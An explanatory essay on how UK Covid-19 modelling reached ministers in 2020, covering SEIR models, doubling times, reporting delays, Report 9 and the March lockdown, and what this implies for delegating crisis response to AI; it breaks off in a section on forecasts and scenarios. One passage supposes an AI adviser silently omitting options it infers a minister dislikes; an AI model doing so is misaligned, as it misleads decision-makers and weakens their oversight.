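# What outbreak modelling teaches about delegating crisis response to AI

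## How epidemic models work and how their results reach a decision

Epidemic modelling uses mathematics to describe how an infection spreads through a population and to work out what could follow if people or their governments behaved differently. British governments have drawn on it for decades. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) lists the human form of mad cow disease in the 1990s, foot-and-mouth disease in livestock in 2001 and pandemic influenza in 2009 among the outbreaks for which modellers supplied evidence. During Covid-19, modelling results reached prime ministers within days and informed decisions to close schools, shut pubs and tell whole populations to stay at home.

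That experience is a useful precedent for using AI in a crisis, because governments had to rely on calculations that few ministers could check, in a hurry, with poor data and many lives at stake. But unlike an epidemic model, an AI agent (a system, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of steps towards a goal) can act and, to some extent, choose the question it answers.

### The compartment model

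Most epidemic models descend from the compartment model, which sorts a population of N people into boxes and counts the flow between them. The common SEIR version has four boxes. S people are susceptible. E people are exposed, meaning that they carry the infection but cannot yet pass it on. I people are infectious, and Z people have recovered and are immune. (Textbooks write R for the last box, which invites confusion with the reproduction number.)

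Three rates move people along. The first, β, is the number of people whom one infectious person would infect per day if everybody else were susceptible; it bundles together how many contacts people have and how often a contact transmits the virus. The second, σ, is the rate at which exposed people become infectious, so the average wait is 1/σ days. The third, γ, is the rate at which infectious people recover, after 1/γ days on average. Writing dS/dt for the change in S per day, the whole model is:

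- dS/dt = −βSI/N
- dE/dt = βSI/N − σE
- dI/dt = σE − γI
- dZ/dt = γI

The model counts people as they move from one box to the next. Each of the I infectious people would infect β others a day if everyone they met were susceptible. Only a fraction S/N of those people are, so βSI/N people move from the first box to the second each day.

Suppose a city of a million people has 100 infectious residents, β is 0.5, and people spend an average of four days in the exposed box and five in the infectious one. Over the first day, the 100 infect about 50 others, and about 20 of them recover. The infectious box therefore shrinks to roughly 80, while the number of people carrying the virus rises from 100 to 130, because the newly infected are in the exposed box, where nobody can see them.

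Adding the second and third equations gives the condition for growth. The number of people carrying the infection, E + I, changes by βSI/N − γI per day, which equals γI(R − 1), where R = (β/γ) × (S/N). So infections rise when R is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. In the example, R starts at 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. It falls as the number of susceptible people shrinks, or when a lockdown or people's own caution reduces contacts and so lowers β.

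The models that governments use have many more boxes, split by age, region or vaccination status. But they share the simple version's main weakness, which is that they need values for β, σ and γ, and nobody has measured these well in the first weeks of a new disease. The simple version also assumes that the million residents mix at random, which isn't true of any real city.

### Reproduction number and doubling time

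The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Its value before anybody is immune is the basic reproduction number, R₀. SPI-M-O, the UK government's committee of outbreak modellers, gave this definition early in the pandemic, along with the test of whether R₀ exceeds one, in its *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020). A government can use R to judge how much transmission it has to prevent. To bring R down to 1, measures must prevent a share 1 − 1/R of infections, which is 60% if R is 2.5.

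R is the number of infections each infected person causes, however long that takes, so it doesn't show how fast an epidemic is growing. The growth rate r does, because it is the proportion by which infections increase per day. While r stays constant, infections grow exponentially, as e^(rt), and double every T = ln 2 / r days, or about 0.69/r. Later in the epidemic, SPI-M-O estimated growth at 4% to 7% a day and converted this to a doubling time of 10 to 15 days.

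Converting one measure to the other requires assumptions about the disease. In the SEIR model, R₀ = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ). If people are exposed for four days and infectious for five on average, an R₀ of 2.5 means cases double about every 5.4 days. If those periods are two days and three, cases double about every 3 days at the same R₀. A minister who hears only that R is 2.5 cannot tell which of these epidemics is under way, and the second requires a much faster response.

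Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, ran the same exercise in the other direction. Starting from a single growth rate of 0.25 a day, they obtained values of R₀ from 2 to 5, depending mostly on how much transmission they assumed happens before symptoms. They concluded that the growth rate and the delay before cases show up are often more informative than a precise R₀ for deciding when to act. This seems right for the opening weeks of an epidemic, but less clearly so later, when a government has to decide which restrictions it can safely lift and the share of transmission to prevent matters again.

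Infections can also rise much faster than they fall, which surprises people. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues give an example from the debate about relaxing the rules over Christmas 2020. In a model without the exposed box, infections change by a factor of e^(γ(R−1)t) over t days. If R is 2 during the holiday and 0.8 under lockdown, the exponent rises by γ for each day of relaxation and falls by only 0.2γ for each day of lockdown, so it takes five days of lockdown to undo one day of relaxation.

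### What a delay costs

Officials never see infections as they happen. From a list of cases collected worldwide, Pellis and colleagues estimated that symptoms appeared on average about 4.9 days after infection. Using British records, they estimated that another 5.1 days or so passed between first symptoms and hospital. From 13 March 2020 the UK told people with symptoms to isolate at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care, so a typical infection could not enter the count for about ten days. Testing and reporting added to the delay. On the same day SAGE, the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, found that data had been reaching modellers 5 to 7 days late and that the country therefore had more cases than previously thought, according to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020). Together, these delays meant that modellers were looking at infections from about two weeks earlier.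 Even a nowcast, an estimate of the present state of an epidemic from delayed and incomplete data, has to rely on assumptions to cover that gap.

How much this matters depends on the doubling time. If infections double every T days, then a delay of d days contains d/T doublings, and infections grow over the delay by a factor of

2^(d/T).

The same result follows from the growth rate, since e^(rd) with r = ln 2 / T is 2^(d/T).

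| Delay | Growth at T = 3 days | Growth at T = 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.0 times | 2.6 times |
| 9 days | 8 times | 3.5 times |
| 14 days | 25 times | 7.0 times |
| 21 days | 128 times | 18 times |

A week's delay multiplies infections by about 5 in the faster epidemic and by about 2.6 in the slower one. The formula assumes that T stays constant, but T will change if frightened people start staying at home, so the lower rows show what could happen rather than what to expect. Data from the UK do resemble the nine-day row. Pellis and colleagues found that after the first national measure, the 13 March advice to isolate with symptoms, confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for about nine days and rose roughly eightfold before growth slowed.

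A two-day error in the doubling time, T, can change the date when hospitals run out of intensive care beds by six days. On 18 March 2020, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned the prime minister in a paper that London's 800 intensive care beds would be full in 15 days if numbers doubled every 5 to 6 days (extracts in UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). Covid-19 patients already occupied just over 100 of those beds, so filling them all would take three doublings, from 100 to 200 to 400 to 800. If T is 3 days instead of 5, that takes nine days instead of 15, and the date moves from 2 April to 27 March. Doubling the number of beds would delay the date by only one doubling time.

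A government can also shorten the delay. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated a rule that tightens or loosens restrictions as case counts change. With rapid public testing and a 2-day delay, the rule led to 80% fewer cases than with hospital testing and a 14-day delay, and required slightly milder restrictions on average. The formula implies that a shorter delay helps, but the size of the effect is specific to the simulation.

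### Other kinds of model

Compartment models are mechanistic, meaning that they build the epidemic out of the steps by which people infect one another. A modeller can therefore change a step, for example by closing schools, and calculate what follows. Individual-based models are also mechanistic, but they replace the compartments with simulated people, each with an age, a household and perhaps a workplace or school. This lets a modeller represent household isolation directly, but it requires many more assumptions and much more code. Curve-fitting models extend the pattern in the data without representing how infection spreads. Pellis and colleagues used this simpler method to get their 3-day doubling time, which is essentially the slope of a line through case counts on a logarithmic scale. Such an estimate can be accurate even when the data are very incomplete. If a country confirms only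 one infection in ten, the count is wrong by a factor of ten, but the slope is correct as long as that proportion stays constant. However, a fitted curve cannot be used to calculate the effect of a measure that nobody has yet tried.

The choice of model type matters less than one might expect, at least early in an outbreak. When modellers compared results on 25 March 2020, SPI-M-O (2020) attributed the gap between the Warwick and Imperial College London models mainly to Warwick's longer doubling time and its lack of full household structure. It judged doubling time to be the most important epidemiological factor in the severity of a worst case, and settled on 3.3 days for planning.

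### From the data to the minister

In the formal British chain of advice, university groups and public health agencies analyse the data and send their results to SPI-M-O, the modelling sub-group, which agrees a common position and passes it to SAGE. SAGE weighs it with evidence from other disciplines and reports to COBR (named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms), the government's crisis committee, where ministers decide. According to *SAGE Guidance* (2024), the government chief scientific adviser would usually represent SAGE at COBR and should be able to explain the full range of its views, including those from other specialities. Hallett (2025), chair of the UK's statutory public inquiry into the pandemic (the Covid Inquiry), stresses in *Core decision-making and political governance* that SAGE gives scientific advice and does not make or carry out policy.

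An estimate of the doubling time passed down this chain in March 2020. On 16 March Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told the public that without drastic action cases could double every 5 or 6 days. This was SAGE's view at the time and was in line with published estimates based mostly on Chinese data. The Imperial College model used a doubling time of 5 days, according to *Epidemic interventions*, while researchers at the University of Manchester were arguing that it was closer to 3 days.

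The Manchester group had compared confirmed cases across European countries and checked them against Italian hospital and intensive care figures. They took the result to the modelling committee on 20 March. At the same meeting, a team from Public Health England presented a separate analysis of English cases and deaths, which also gave a doubling time of 3 days. That day's agreed statement, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), put the doubling time for intensive care cases at 3 to 5 days and judged it very likely that London would run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even if new measures began at once. The modellers cautioned that infections caught inside hospitals might account for part of the rise, and that the uncertainty was too great to model the effect of further measures meaningfully.

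*SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) records that three days later, on 23 March, SAGE put R at 2.6 to 2.8 and the doubling time for intensive care patients at 3 to 4 days. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, reported the figures to COBR, which met by video at five o'clock that afternoon with Johnson in the chair. The COBR minutes (Cabinet Office, 2020) are slightly garbled. They record Vallance as giving a "rate of infection by a single person" of 2.6 to 2.8, adding that "this doubled in Intensive Care Units", and then giving a rate that doubled every three to five days. The doubling should refer to the number of intensive care patients, not to R. Vallance may have put it loosely, or the note-taker may have misheard. The figures stayed roughly the same between the two meetings, but the description of what they measured became confused. Neither set of minutes includes the caution about infections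 caught in hospital beside the doubling time. COBR agreed that people should stay at home with few exceptions, and that the announcement would follow at 8.30 that evening.

Pellis and colleagues call the speed of spread key evidence for closing pubs and restaurants on 20 March, and the 3-day doubling time and nine-day delay together key evidence for the lockdown. This is the modellers' own account of their influence. In the COBR minutes, Johnson opened and closed the discussion with a different reason, that too few people were keeping their distance. The two reasons are compatible, since a faster epidemic leaves less room for poor compliance, but nobody could reconstruct the modellers' argument from the minutes.

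A group of civil servants, the SPI-M-O secretariat, worked between modellers and ministers. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues describe them as scientists who turned policy requests into questions that a model could address, then turned the results back into advice. The committee wanted at least two independent analyses of each question. From about May 2020 it also statistically combined estimates of R from several models, usually at least three, into a single result called an ensemble. *Chapter 5* (2023), the modelling chapter of an official review written for future chief medical officers and scientific advisers, says this made the results more robust but took more time.

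Hallett found that SAGE's established route to COBR lapsed after the first months of the pandemic. A set of ministerial groups took over in mid-March 2020, and Vallance told the Covid Inquiry that it was less clear how science advice fed into them. In May, simpler committees for strategy and operations replaced those groups. The government has since made a similar pair of committees its recommended default in a crisis, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026).

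Britain's modellers mostly stayed in their universities, an arrangement *Chapter 5* calls almost unique, while Denmark, the Netherlands and Australia brought technical modelling expertise into government. Modellers outside government are freer to publish and to disagree, but those inside are presumably closer to the people who know what decision is coming.

### Advising on a response and executing one

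The models in this chain only produced numbers. People argued over the numbers, and other people gave the orders. To compare this with what an AI system might do, it helps to grade how far a system may act by itself, which we call its delegation level.

In January 2020, just before the pandemic, Shearer, Moss and colleagues published *Infectious disease pandemic planning and response*. They observed that governments had models to describe an outbreak and models to compare interventions, but no agreed way to use either to make decisions. They proposed a system to fill this gap, using the distribution of antiviral drugs in an influenza pandemic in Australia as their example. The system would update as data came in and offer strategies specifying what to do, how much of it and when. It would present these as options rather than give a single best answer, and decision-makers would choose, because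 no model could capture all the social, political and ethical considerations. That places the system at the second of five levels. The later rows of the table extend the drug example beyond anything Shearer and colleagues proposed.

| Delegation level | What the system may do | Example with a stock of antiviral drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Describe the situation | Estimates how easily the virus spreads and how severe it is |
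| Recommend | Propose or rank options | Proposes treating patients' contacts as well as patients |
| Act after approval | Carry out an action once a person agrees | Prepares delivery orders and sends them when an official signs |
| Act unless stopped | Carry out an action unless a person objects in time | Sends the orders at noon unless the official cancels them |
| Act alone | Carry out actions with no routine human part | Redirects deliveries as its estimates change; officials read the log later |

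Three common terms describe the human's role in this arrangement. A human in the loop must approve each action, as at the third level. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene, as at the fourth. With a human out of the loop, nobody has a routine part in the action. These terms describe who has the power to stop the system, but not whether that person has the time and knowledge to use it well.

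The important distinction is between the second level and the third. Up to the second level, the system only advises on a response, so a mistake has no effect unless somebody acts on it. From the third level up, the system carries out the response itself, and its mistakes take effect unless somebody catches them. This distinction concerns what the system is permitted to do, and a system that only advises can still have influence. SPI-M-O's estimate of 3 to 5 days had no authority but may still have changed what a government did, and an official who signs whatever the system recommends has delegated more to it than the organisation chart shows.

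The same software can also operate at different levels, depending on how its output is used. The feedback rule in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* uses case counts to calculate how strict restrictions should be. The rule recommends if a minister reads its output each week and then decides, and it executes if its output changes the legal restrictions directly.

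## Who sets the question: objectives, options and the UK lockdown of March 2020

An epidemic model produces results only for the measures people put into it, and people then have to decide which results would be acceptable. Until the middle of March 2020, British modellers were mostly calculating how to spread a single wave of infection over a longer period. By 23 March the government was trying to stop the wave. The estimated death toll of the first plan had hardly changed, but the government had decided it was unacceptable.

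### The plan to flatten one wave

*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), written for the Covid Inquiry, defines the two possible strategies. Mitigation slows transmission but leaves R above 1, so the virus keeps spreading, with a lower and later peak, until enough people are immune. Suppression uses stricter measures to push R below 1 long before that point, so that infections fall. Ferguson led the Covid-19 team at Imperial College London and was describing events he took part in. He could not recall officials in Britain or the United States discussing long-term suppression of a pandemic before 2020. British plans had at most considered mitigation.

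The compartment model shows how little mitigation can achieve. At an R₀ of 2.5, R falls to 1 without restrictions once 60% of the population is immune, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. Without a vaccine, a government that wants to lift its measures and avoid a second wave must let at least that share catch the disease. In a population of about 67 million, that means about 360,000 deaths if 0.9% of infected people die, as Imperial estimated for the UK. With no measures at all, the epidemic would overshoot the threshold, infecting more than 80% of people and killing about 500,000. Flattening the wave could therefore prevent roughly a quarter of the deaths. To prevent more, the government would also have to keep the virus away from the people most likely to die of it.

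SPI-M-O's first papers on restrictions, on 3 and 10 February, covered closing schools and universities, limiting mass gatherings and wearing masks, but only as ways to delay the peak. On 25 February Ferguson's team gave SAGE a paper on stronger combinations of measures. The measures included isolating cases for seven days and their households for 14, and cutting social contact outside home, school and work by 75%. Some combinations pushed R below 1.

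So the team had modelled suppression three weeks before the government adopted it, but they counted the result as a drawback. Measures that were "too effective", they wrote, merely delayed infections until after the government lifted the measures. Whitty immediately responded that the delayed epidemic might arrive in autumn or winter, when the NHS is busiest. For the next two weeks, SAGE asked for modelling of options that would flatten the curve without a second peak.

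The calculation was sound. The paper covered one year, and without a vaccine a delay of some months does little good. Delay is more valuable if something better, such as a vaccine, is likely to arrive in the meantime. Ferguson recalled that until late March or early April, SAGE had no serious discussion of when a vaccine might be ready.

The advice on timing also depended on the strategy. A government that chooses suppression should act as early as possible, but one that chooses mitigation can wait until perhaps a month before the peak, because measures that start too early leave too many people susceptible when they end. Before 13 March, SAGE assumed mitigation in all its discussions of timing. The Inquiry later concluded that Britain might have avoided lockdown altogether if voluntary steps, such as isolating whole households, had come before 16 March, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too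 little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. The Inquiry also endorsed an estimate that locking down a week earlier would have meant 23,000 fewer deaths in England.

By 3 March SAGE had independent models of mitigation from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and they gave similar results. A summary paper for that day's meeting warned that in the reasonable worst case, the severe but plausible scenario used for planning, demand for hospital beds would still greatly exceed supply. Calling this a worst case may have softened the warning. Ferguson thought the scenario's 1% fatality rate was the likely value, but SAGE's minutes described the true rate as probably lower. The BBC reported that Vallance later told the Inquiry the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

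### A paper nobody had asked for

One modeller did propose suppression as a serious option. On 1 March Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's at Imperial, drafted a paper comparing 464,000 deaths in a rapid wave with 148 if immediate suppression succeeded. Riley admitted the comparison looked strange, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023). But China had just committed to controlling the virus and restarting its economy at the same time, and he thought Britain had to consider whether it could do the same.

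Ferguson replied that "everyone in policy circles" knew R could be brought below 1, but that there was no appetite for the draconian measures required. A week later he said he did not want the paper to appear as an official report of the Imperial team. Riley hesitated to send it to SPI-M-O because he feared it would disrupt the committee's work and might be professionally risky for him, but he sent it anyway on 10 March.

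Some of Ferguson's objections were scientific. A later version of the paper assumed that infections would become four to five times as deadly once hospitals were full, and that frightened people would change their behaviour enough to stretch the epidemic to as much as 18 months. Ferguson found the first assumption hard to defend in detail and thought the second was inconsistent with the historical record. These are fair criticisms of the model, but they don't settle whether Britain should have been considering suppression, and Riley thought the case for suppression needed no modelling.

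### Report 9

By 10 March Ferguson was worried that officials thought the projections were unlikely to come true. At SAGE that day he asked the people from Downing Street whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. Afterwards he wrote to Ben Warner, an adviser to Johnson. He said that if the prime minister and cabinet understood what was likely to happen and were still happy to proceed, their decision had a rational, scientifically supported basis. The worst outcome, in his view, would be to choose mitigation and then judge its consequences unacceptable in the middle of a national crisis. If ministers found the numbers unacceptable, he wrote, they needed to say so now.

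Ferguson's team then combined its work on mitigation with new calculations on suppression in a paper known as Report 9. They finished it on 15 March, gave it to the government on the 16th and published it at five o'clock that afternoon. They used CovidSim, an individual-based model that Ferguson had originally built for influenza. Outside programmers later criticised its code. Report 9 assumed that R₀ was between 2 and 2.6, that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment, and that 30% of those patients would need intensive care.

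The mitigation strategy in Report 9 combined home isolation of cases, quarantine of their households and a 75% cut in social contact for people over 70. Under suppression, the whole population would cut its contacts outside home and work by 75%, and schools and universities might close too. The main results were these:

| | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with no measures | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
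| Deaths with the best mitigation | about 250,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
| Peak intensive-care demand with no measures | over 30 times capacity | over 30 times capacity |
| Peak intensive-care demand with the best mitigation | at least 8 times surge capacity | at least 8 times surge capacity |

The British figure for mitigation is lower than the 360,000 in the simple calculation above, presumably because the team assumed that older people could largely avoid infection while everybody else lived normally. Ferguson called this assumption optimistic and said he kept it to show that hospitals would be overwhelmed even so. In the simulations, suppression kept hospitals from being overwhelmed, but social distancing had to be in force for about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, which might take 18 months or more. The restrictions switched on and off as intensive-care admissions crossed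 a threshold.

The conclusion about hospitals did not depend on precise values. Projected deaths are proportional to the assumed fatality rate, and hospital demand to the assumed admission rate. If both rates had been a third of what the team assumed, mitigation would still have required more than twice as many intensive-care beds as the country could provide. The model left out voluntary changes in behaviour, so the figures with no measures are a benchmark rather than a forecast.

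Report 9 also states that "epidemic suppression is the only viable strategy at the current time". The word "viable" combines a calculation that mitigation would fill the intensive-care beds many times over with a judgement, which the model could not supply, that a government must not let that happen. Ferguson accepted that the sentence clearly proposed a policy, but defended it by saying that Britain had in effect made the decision the day before.

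### From 13 to 23 March

SAGE's meeting on 13 March was sometimes tense and heated, according to Ferguson. The first data from systematic surveillance of NHS hospitals had begun to arrive. He asked the NHS England representatives whether the health service could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, even with extra beds. They said it could not. Staff had told him this informally, but he had never heard them say it at SAGE.

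The next day officials asked his team for simple slides showing the difference between mitigation and suppression, and Ferguson believed that ministers saw them on 15 March. On 16 March SAGE advised introducing stronger measures rapidly, and Johnson asked the public to avoid non-essential contact and to work from home if possible. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* recounts that these requests were advisory and that the mandatory lockdown did not begin until 23 March. In between, the government announced the closure of schools on 18 March and of pubs and restaurants on 20 March.

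Report 9 cannot explain the last of these steps. Its strictest package resembled the measures of 16 to 20 March more than the lockdown that followed, and the report uses the word "lockdown" only once. Ferguson's team presented no new work to SAGE on 23 March. By then the modellers had found that the epidemic was growing faster than they had assumed, and Johnson was worried that too few people were keeping their distance.

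Its part in the change of strategy on 16 March is harder to judge. Ferguson said SAGE shifted because the government had come to regard overwhelmed hospitals as unacceptable, and because early data from intensive-care units suggested that the epidemic was much further along than people had thought. Report 9 instead emphasised that experience in Italy and the UK had doubled the intensive-care demand assumed in earlier planning.

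The assumptions listed in Ferguson's statement make that doubling look less important. On 1 March a working group had agreed that 8% of infected people would need hospital and 15% of those would need intensive care, or 1.2% of everyone infected. Report 9 used 4.4% and 30%, which comes to 1.3%. The share of hospital patients needing intensive care doubled, but the share of infected people needing hospital fell by almost half. The two accounts may use different starting points. On these numbers, though, SAGE could have learned on 3 March most of what it concluded on 16 March.

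The model's effect is also hard to separate from Italy's. The 30% figure came from Italian clinical reports and discussions with the NHS. Ferguson was not convinced that Britain could impose such measures until northern Italy did so in late February. He had warned Whitty and Vallance on 21 February that, without its own strategy, Britain risked being "bounced" into copying Italy, an approach he then thought unsustainable.

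Analysts in Downing Street were also working on the problem. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, told MPs in 2021 that he and Warner sketched a new plan on a whiteboard on the evening of 13 March. An exhibit list published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry includes Cummings's image of a rough model from that date. Warner had received Ferguson's email three days earlier, so this work was not independent of the academic modelling.

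Report 9 was therefore published too late to cause the change of strategy in Britain, though its results probably contributed through the slides and the SAGE meetings. SAGE had received a similar warning on 3 March but had gone on refining mitigation. The strategy most likely changed because hospital figures and a plain answer from the NHS made people take seriously a result they already had. Imperial's model was not essential to that result, since Ferguson's team later got almost identical results for the UK from a much simpler compartment model, and the London School's compartment model had also given very similar ones.

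### How the questions were framed

In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the themes and lessons volume of her report, Hallett (2025) found that some government requests for advice were vague or too broad. Others were, in Vallance's words, "too granular for the evidence that was available", and SPI-M-O struggled with requests to model very specific policies.

At the end of February, for example, Whitty asked Ferguson to look at the effect of restricting mass gatherings. Ferguson quickly searched for studies of how people spend their time, and estimated that pubs, restaurants, cinemas, stadiums and similar places accounted for 5.3% of the hours people spent outside home, school and work. He then assumed that crowding made transmission there three times as likely, which gave a 16% reduction in transmission outside those three settings. The threefold figure was his best judgement, so in March the 16% was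 mostly an educated guess, though a later analysis by Public Health England offered some support for it.

While the committee worked on details like this, it neglected the much larger question of whether restrictions could keep the virus contained. Riley told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the modellers were never asked this during February, though they were asked about school closures, delaying the peak and worst cases. Hallett found that the government had not told its advisers clearly what it was trying to achieve or which measures it had ruled out, and that this made them conservative about what they modelled. John Edmunds of the London School, who sat on the committee, said it had been "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies in detail". He had been unsure whether politicians would accept anything so drastic, so the modellers gave lockdown less attention in early March than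 it needed.

Ministers were not solely responsible for this. Much of SPI-M-O's work was uncommissioned, so its members could have studied lockdown earlier without being asked. Pym reported in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the Inquiry also found caution about lockdown among SAGE's own experts. But the modellers had little chance to check their guess about politics. Edmunds said Whitty and Vallance were "scrupulous" about not telling SAGE what was said inside government. This protected the science from political pressure but left the scientists to guess what the politicians wanted.

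Hallett recommended clear channels for requests, somebody to screen and prioritise them, and a better explanation of the government's objectives. The last could backfire, because SPI-M-O would have had even less reason to model a lockdown if ministers had announced in February that they would never order one. Her proposal that advisers give ministers a menu of options seems a better safeguard, provided the menu includes options ministers have said they dislike.

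### The missing economic analysis

The main argument against suppression was the harm it would do to health and the economy, but nobody had calculated that harm. On 9 March Riley urged SPI-M-O's organisers to support closing schools, working from home and any other distancing measure possible. Graham Medley, the committee's co-chair, replied that a full set of restrictions would save lives "but at enormous cost (health, economic etc)". Riley answered that people kept implying it would be better for the economy to let the epidemic run, but he had seen no economic analysis of that option.

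SAGE and SPI-M-O had no remit to consider economic consequences, and Hallett found that the government had no equivalent body for economics. The government relied on the Treasury, which had entered the pandemic without a model of how one would affect the economy. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that her department could model the effects of particular decisions, such as how closing schools would stop parents from working. The Treasury had no estimate of how many jobs or how much output the country would lose with a lockdown or without one.

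Lombardelli had a serious reason for this. To find the cost of a lockdown, an economist has to compare it with what would happen if the government did not order one and infections kept rising. Many people would then stay at home and stop spending anyway, and nobody could predict how many. The Treasury still gave advice that depended on such a comparison. In September 2020 ministers considered a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown meant to interrupt a rise in cases. A briefing for the chancellor called its effects "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse how the economy would fare without one. A month later Johnson was asking for "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

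The process took even less account of other harms. Medley described the links between his committee and SAGE's behavioural scientists as initially "non-existent". In April 2020 the Scottish Government adopted a framework for weighing economic and social harm alongside direct and indirect harm to health, but Hallett found little evidence of substantive economic modelling in any of the four nations. Ministers were therefore comparing detailed projections of deaths with a general impression that restrictions would be ruinous. This could have pushed them towards restrictions, because the deaths had been quantified, or away from them, because nobody had to defend an estimate of the economic cost.

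### "Following the science"

Ministers said they were "following the science", or something close to it, at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. SAGE's minutes did not appear until 29 May, so for most of the spring outsiders could not check what science ministers meant. The economic advice remained unpublished even after that.

Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions. Vallance said that it "elided the advice with the policy", and Alex Thomas, an expert witness on political decision-making, thought that ministers used it as a shield. Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, disagreed, saying that scientists had offered information and politicians had considered it and decided. This was formally true in London too, but the phrase implied that the evidence supported only one policy. Ferguson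 had told Downing Street on 10 March that the evidence could support the existing plan if ministers accepted the deaths that came with it.

As a result, nobody was clearly responsible for choosing between mitigation and suppression. Modellers avoided lockdown partly because they thought ministers would refuse it, while ministers presented their policy as what the scientists advised. Each group could believe the other had ruled lockdown out. The scientists also became the public face of the restrictions, and Hallett thought this might have contributed to the abuse they received.

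### Why a model cannot choose its own objective

Vallance's formula for the proper arrangement was that "science advisers advise and ministers decide". The argument for it, applied to models, runs as follows:

1. A model calculates what would follow from each option it contains, given its assumptions.
2. To rank the options, somebody has to weigh different consequences against one another, such as deaths this spring against lost schooling or lost jobs later.
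3. No measurement of the epidemic can supply those weights. Two people could agree about every number in Report 9 and still disagree about what to do.
4. The weights must therefore come from whoever writes the model's objective.

It follows that the person who sets the objective has already made part of the decision, whether or not that person is the minister.

This does not hold if one option is better in every respect, because then there is nothing to weigh. Suppression might have been such an option. Hallett noted that lockdowns may reduce the total economic cost in the longer term by shortening a pandemic, and Riley suspected that letting the virus spread had no economic advantage. But nobody could establish this in March 2020 without the missing economic figures, and somebody would still have had to decide which outcomes to count.

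A model combining the epidemic with the economy can at least show the trade-off between deaths and economic loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that suppression would cause 200,000 fewer deaths than mitigation and cost the economy £100 billion more. A minister who prefers mitigation on economic grounds is treating the prevention of a death as worth less than £100 billion / 200,000, or £500,000. If frightened people would have stopped going out under mitigation anyway, the extra cost of suppression might be only £40 billion, and the threshold would fall to £200,000. The model can calculate the threshold, but ministers have to decide whether preventing a death is worth that much. The model can also identify options that lead to both more deaths and greater economic loss than an alternative, which no sensible weighting of the two would favour.

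Lombardelli thought a combined model was unworkable, but the Inquiry heard evidence that it was possible, and Hallett recommended that the government try to build one. Part of Ferguson's team later developed models of this kind, mainly for countries other than the UK. The early results would have been very rough because consumer behaviour was so uncertain, but they would still have been better than a briefing that called one option catastrophic and gave no assessment of the other. However, people using a combined model may overlook harms it leaves out because they are hard to measure, such as loneliness or a year of poor teaching.

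### Giving an AI adviser its question

An AI adviser is more flexible than CovidSim. It can write its own models, question its instructions and propose measures that nobody listed. But the standard by which it ranks those measures still comes from the official who wrote its instructions or the company that trained it.

If a minister had asked an AI system in February 2020 to find the measures that would keep the epidemic's peak as low as possible over one year without causing a second wave, it could have tested thousands of schedules overnight. It would have discarded those that pushed R well below 1, because the virus returns when they end, and it might well have recommended waiting until nearer the peak. SAGE was moving towards roughly this advice in early March, and a better optimiser would have reached it sooner and with more confidence.

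An AI system's speed would help with the options that SPI-M-O neglected. The group's members were exhausted and had to choose what to work on, whereas an AI system can quickly run another fifty scenarios. It might still leave out lockdown for the reason Edmunds gave. A system trained to be useful to the person asking may infer from a minister's wording that some measure is unacceptable and omit it without saying so. Edmunds could at least explain his reasoning to an inquiry three years later, but an AI system's records would probably reveal less.

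Officials can guard against this by putting the objective in writing under a minister's name and recording who excluded which options. They should then have the system model the excluded options anyway. A government is entitled to refuse a lockdown, but it should know the likely consequences of refusing. Officials should also ask the system whether any permitted option meets the objective, as Ferguson asked the NHS on 13 March, and whether the advice would change under a different objective. If the advice would change, as the advice on timing did between mitigation and suppression, ministers have a political choice to make before they act on it.

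An unexamined objective is more dangerous in a system that carries out the response itself. Between 3 and 16 March, the government had time to discover that it did not want the outcome it was planning for. A system that had started carrying out the plan on 3 March would have kept timing its measures to the epidemic's peak until somebody changed its instructions.

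## Forecasts, projections, scenarios and worst cases

A model's results are usually shown as a curve on a chart. A minister who sees the curve rise to 2,000 deaths a day needs to know whether the modellers expect that, think it possible, or are only working out what some assumption implies. Modellers have different words for these three cases, but they haven't always used them consistently, and few people outside the field noticed the distinction when they did.

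### What each kind of statement claims

The British government's technical review of the pandemic sorts its modellers' output into nowcasts, projections, medium-term scenarios and scenarios. The reviewers add, in *Chapter 5*, that "modelling is not forecasting", and admit that they had trouble getting this across to decision-makers, the press and the public. With forecasts and reasonable worst cases added, the list looks like this:

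| Kind | What its authors claim | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nowcast | The epidemic is about this size now | Fuller data for the same date fall outside the stated range |
| Forecast | This will happen, with this probability | Over many forecasts, outcomes fall inside the stated ranges too rarely or too often |
| Projection | This will follow within weeks if policy and behaviour stay as they are | They stay as they are, and the numbers still leave the curve |
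| Medium-term scenario | This would follow if R took a given value from a given date | R takes that value, and something else follows |
| Scenario | This would follow if the stated assumptions held | The assumptions hold, and something else follows |
| Reasonable worst case | Planners need not prepare for anything worse | Something worse happens, or the assumptions were never plausible |

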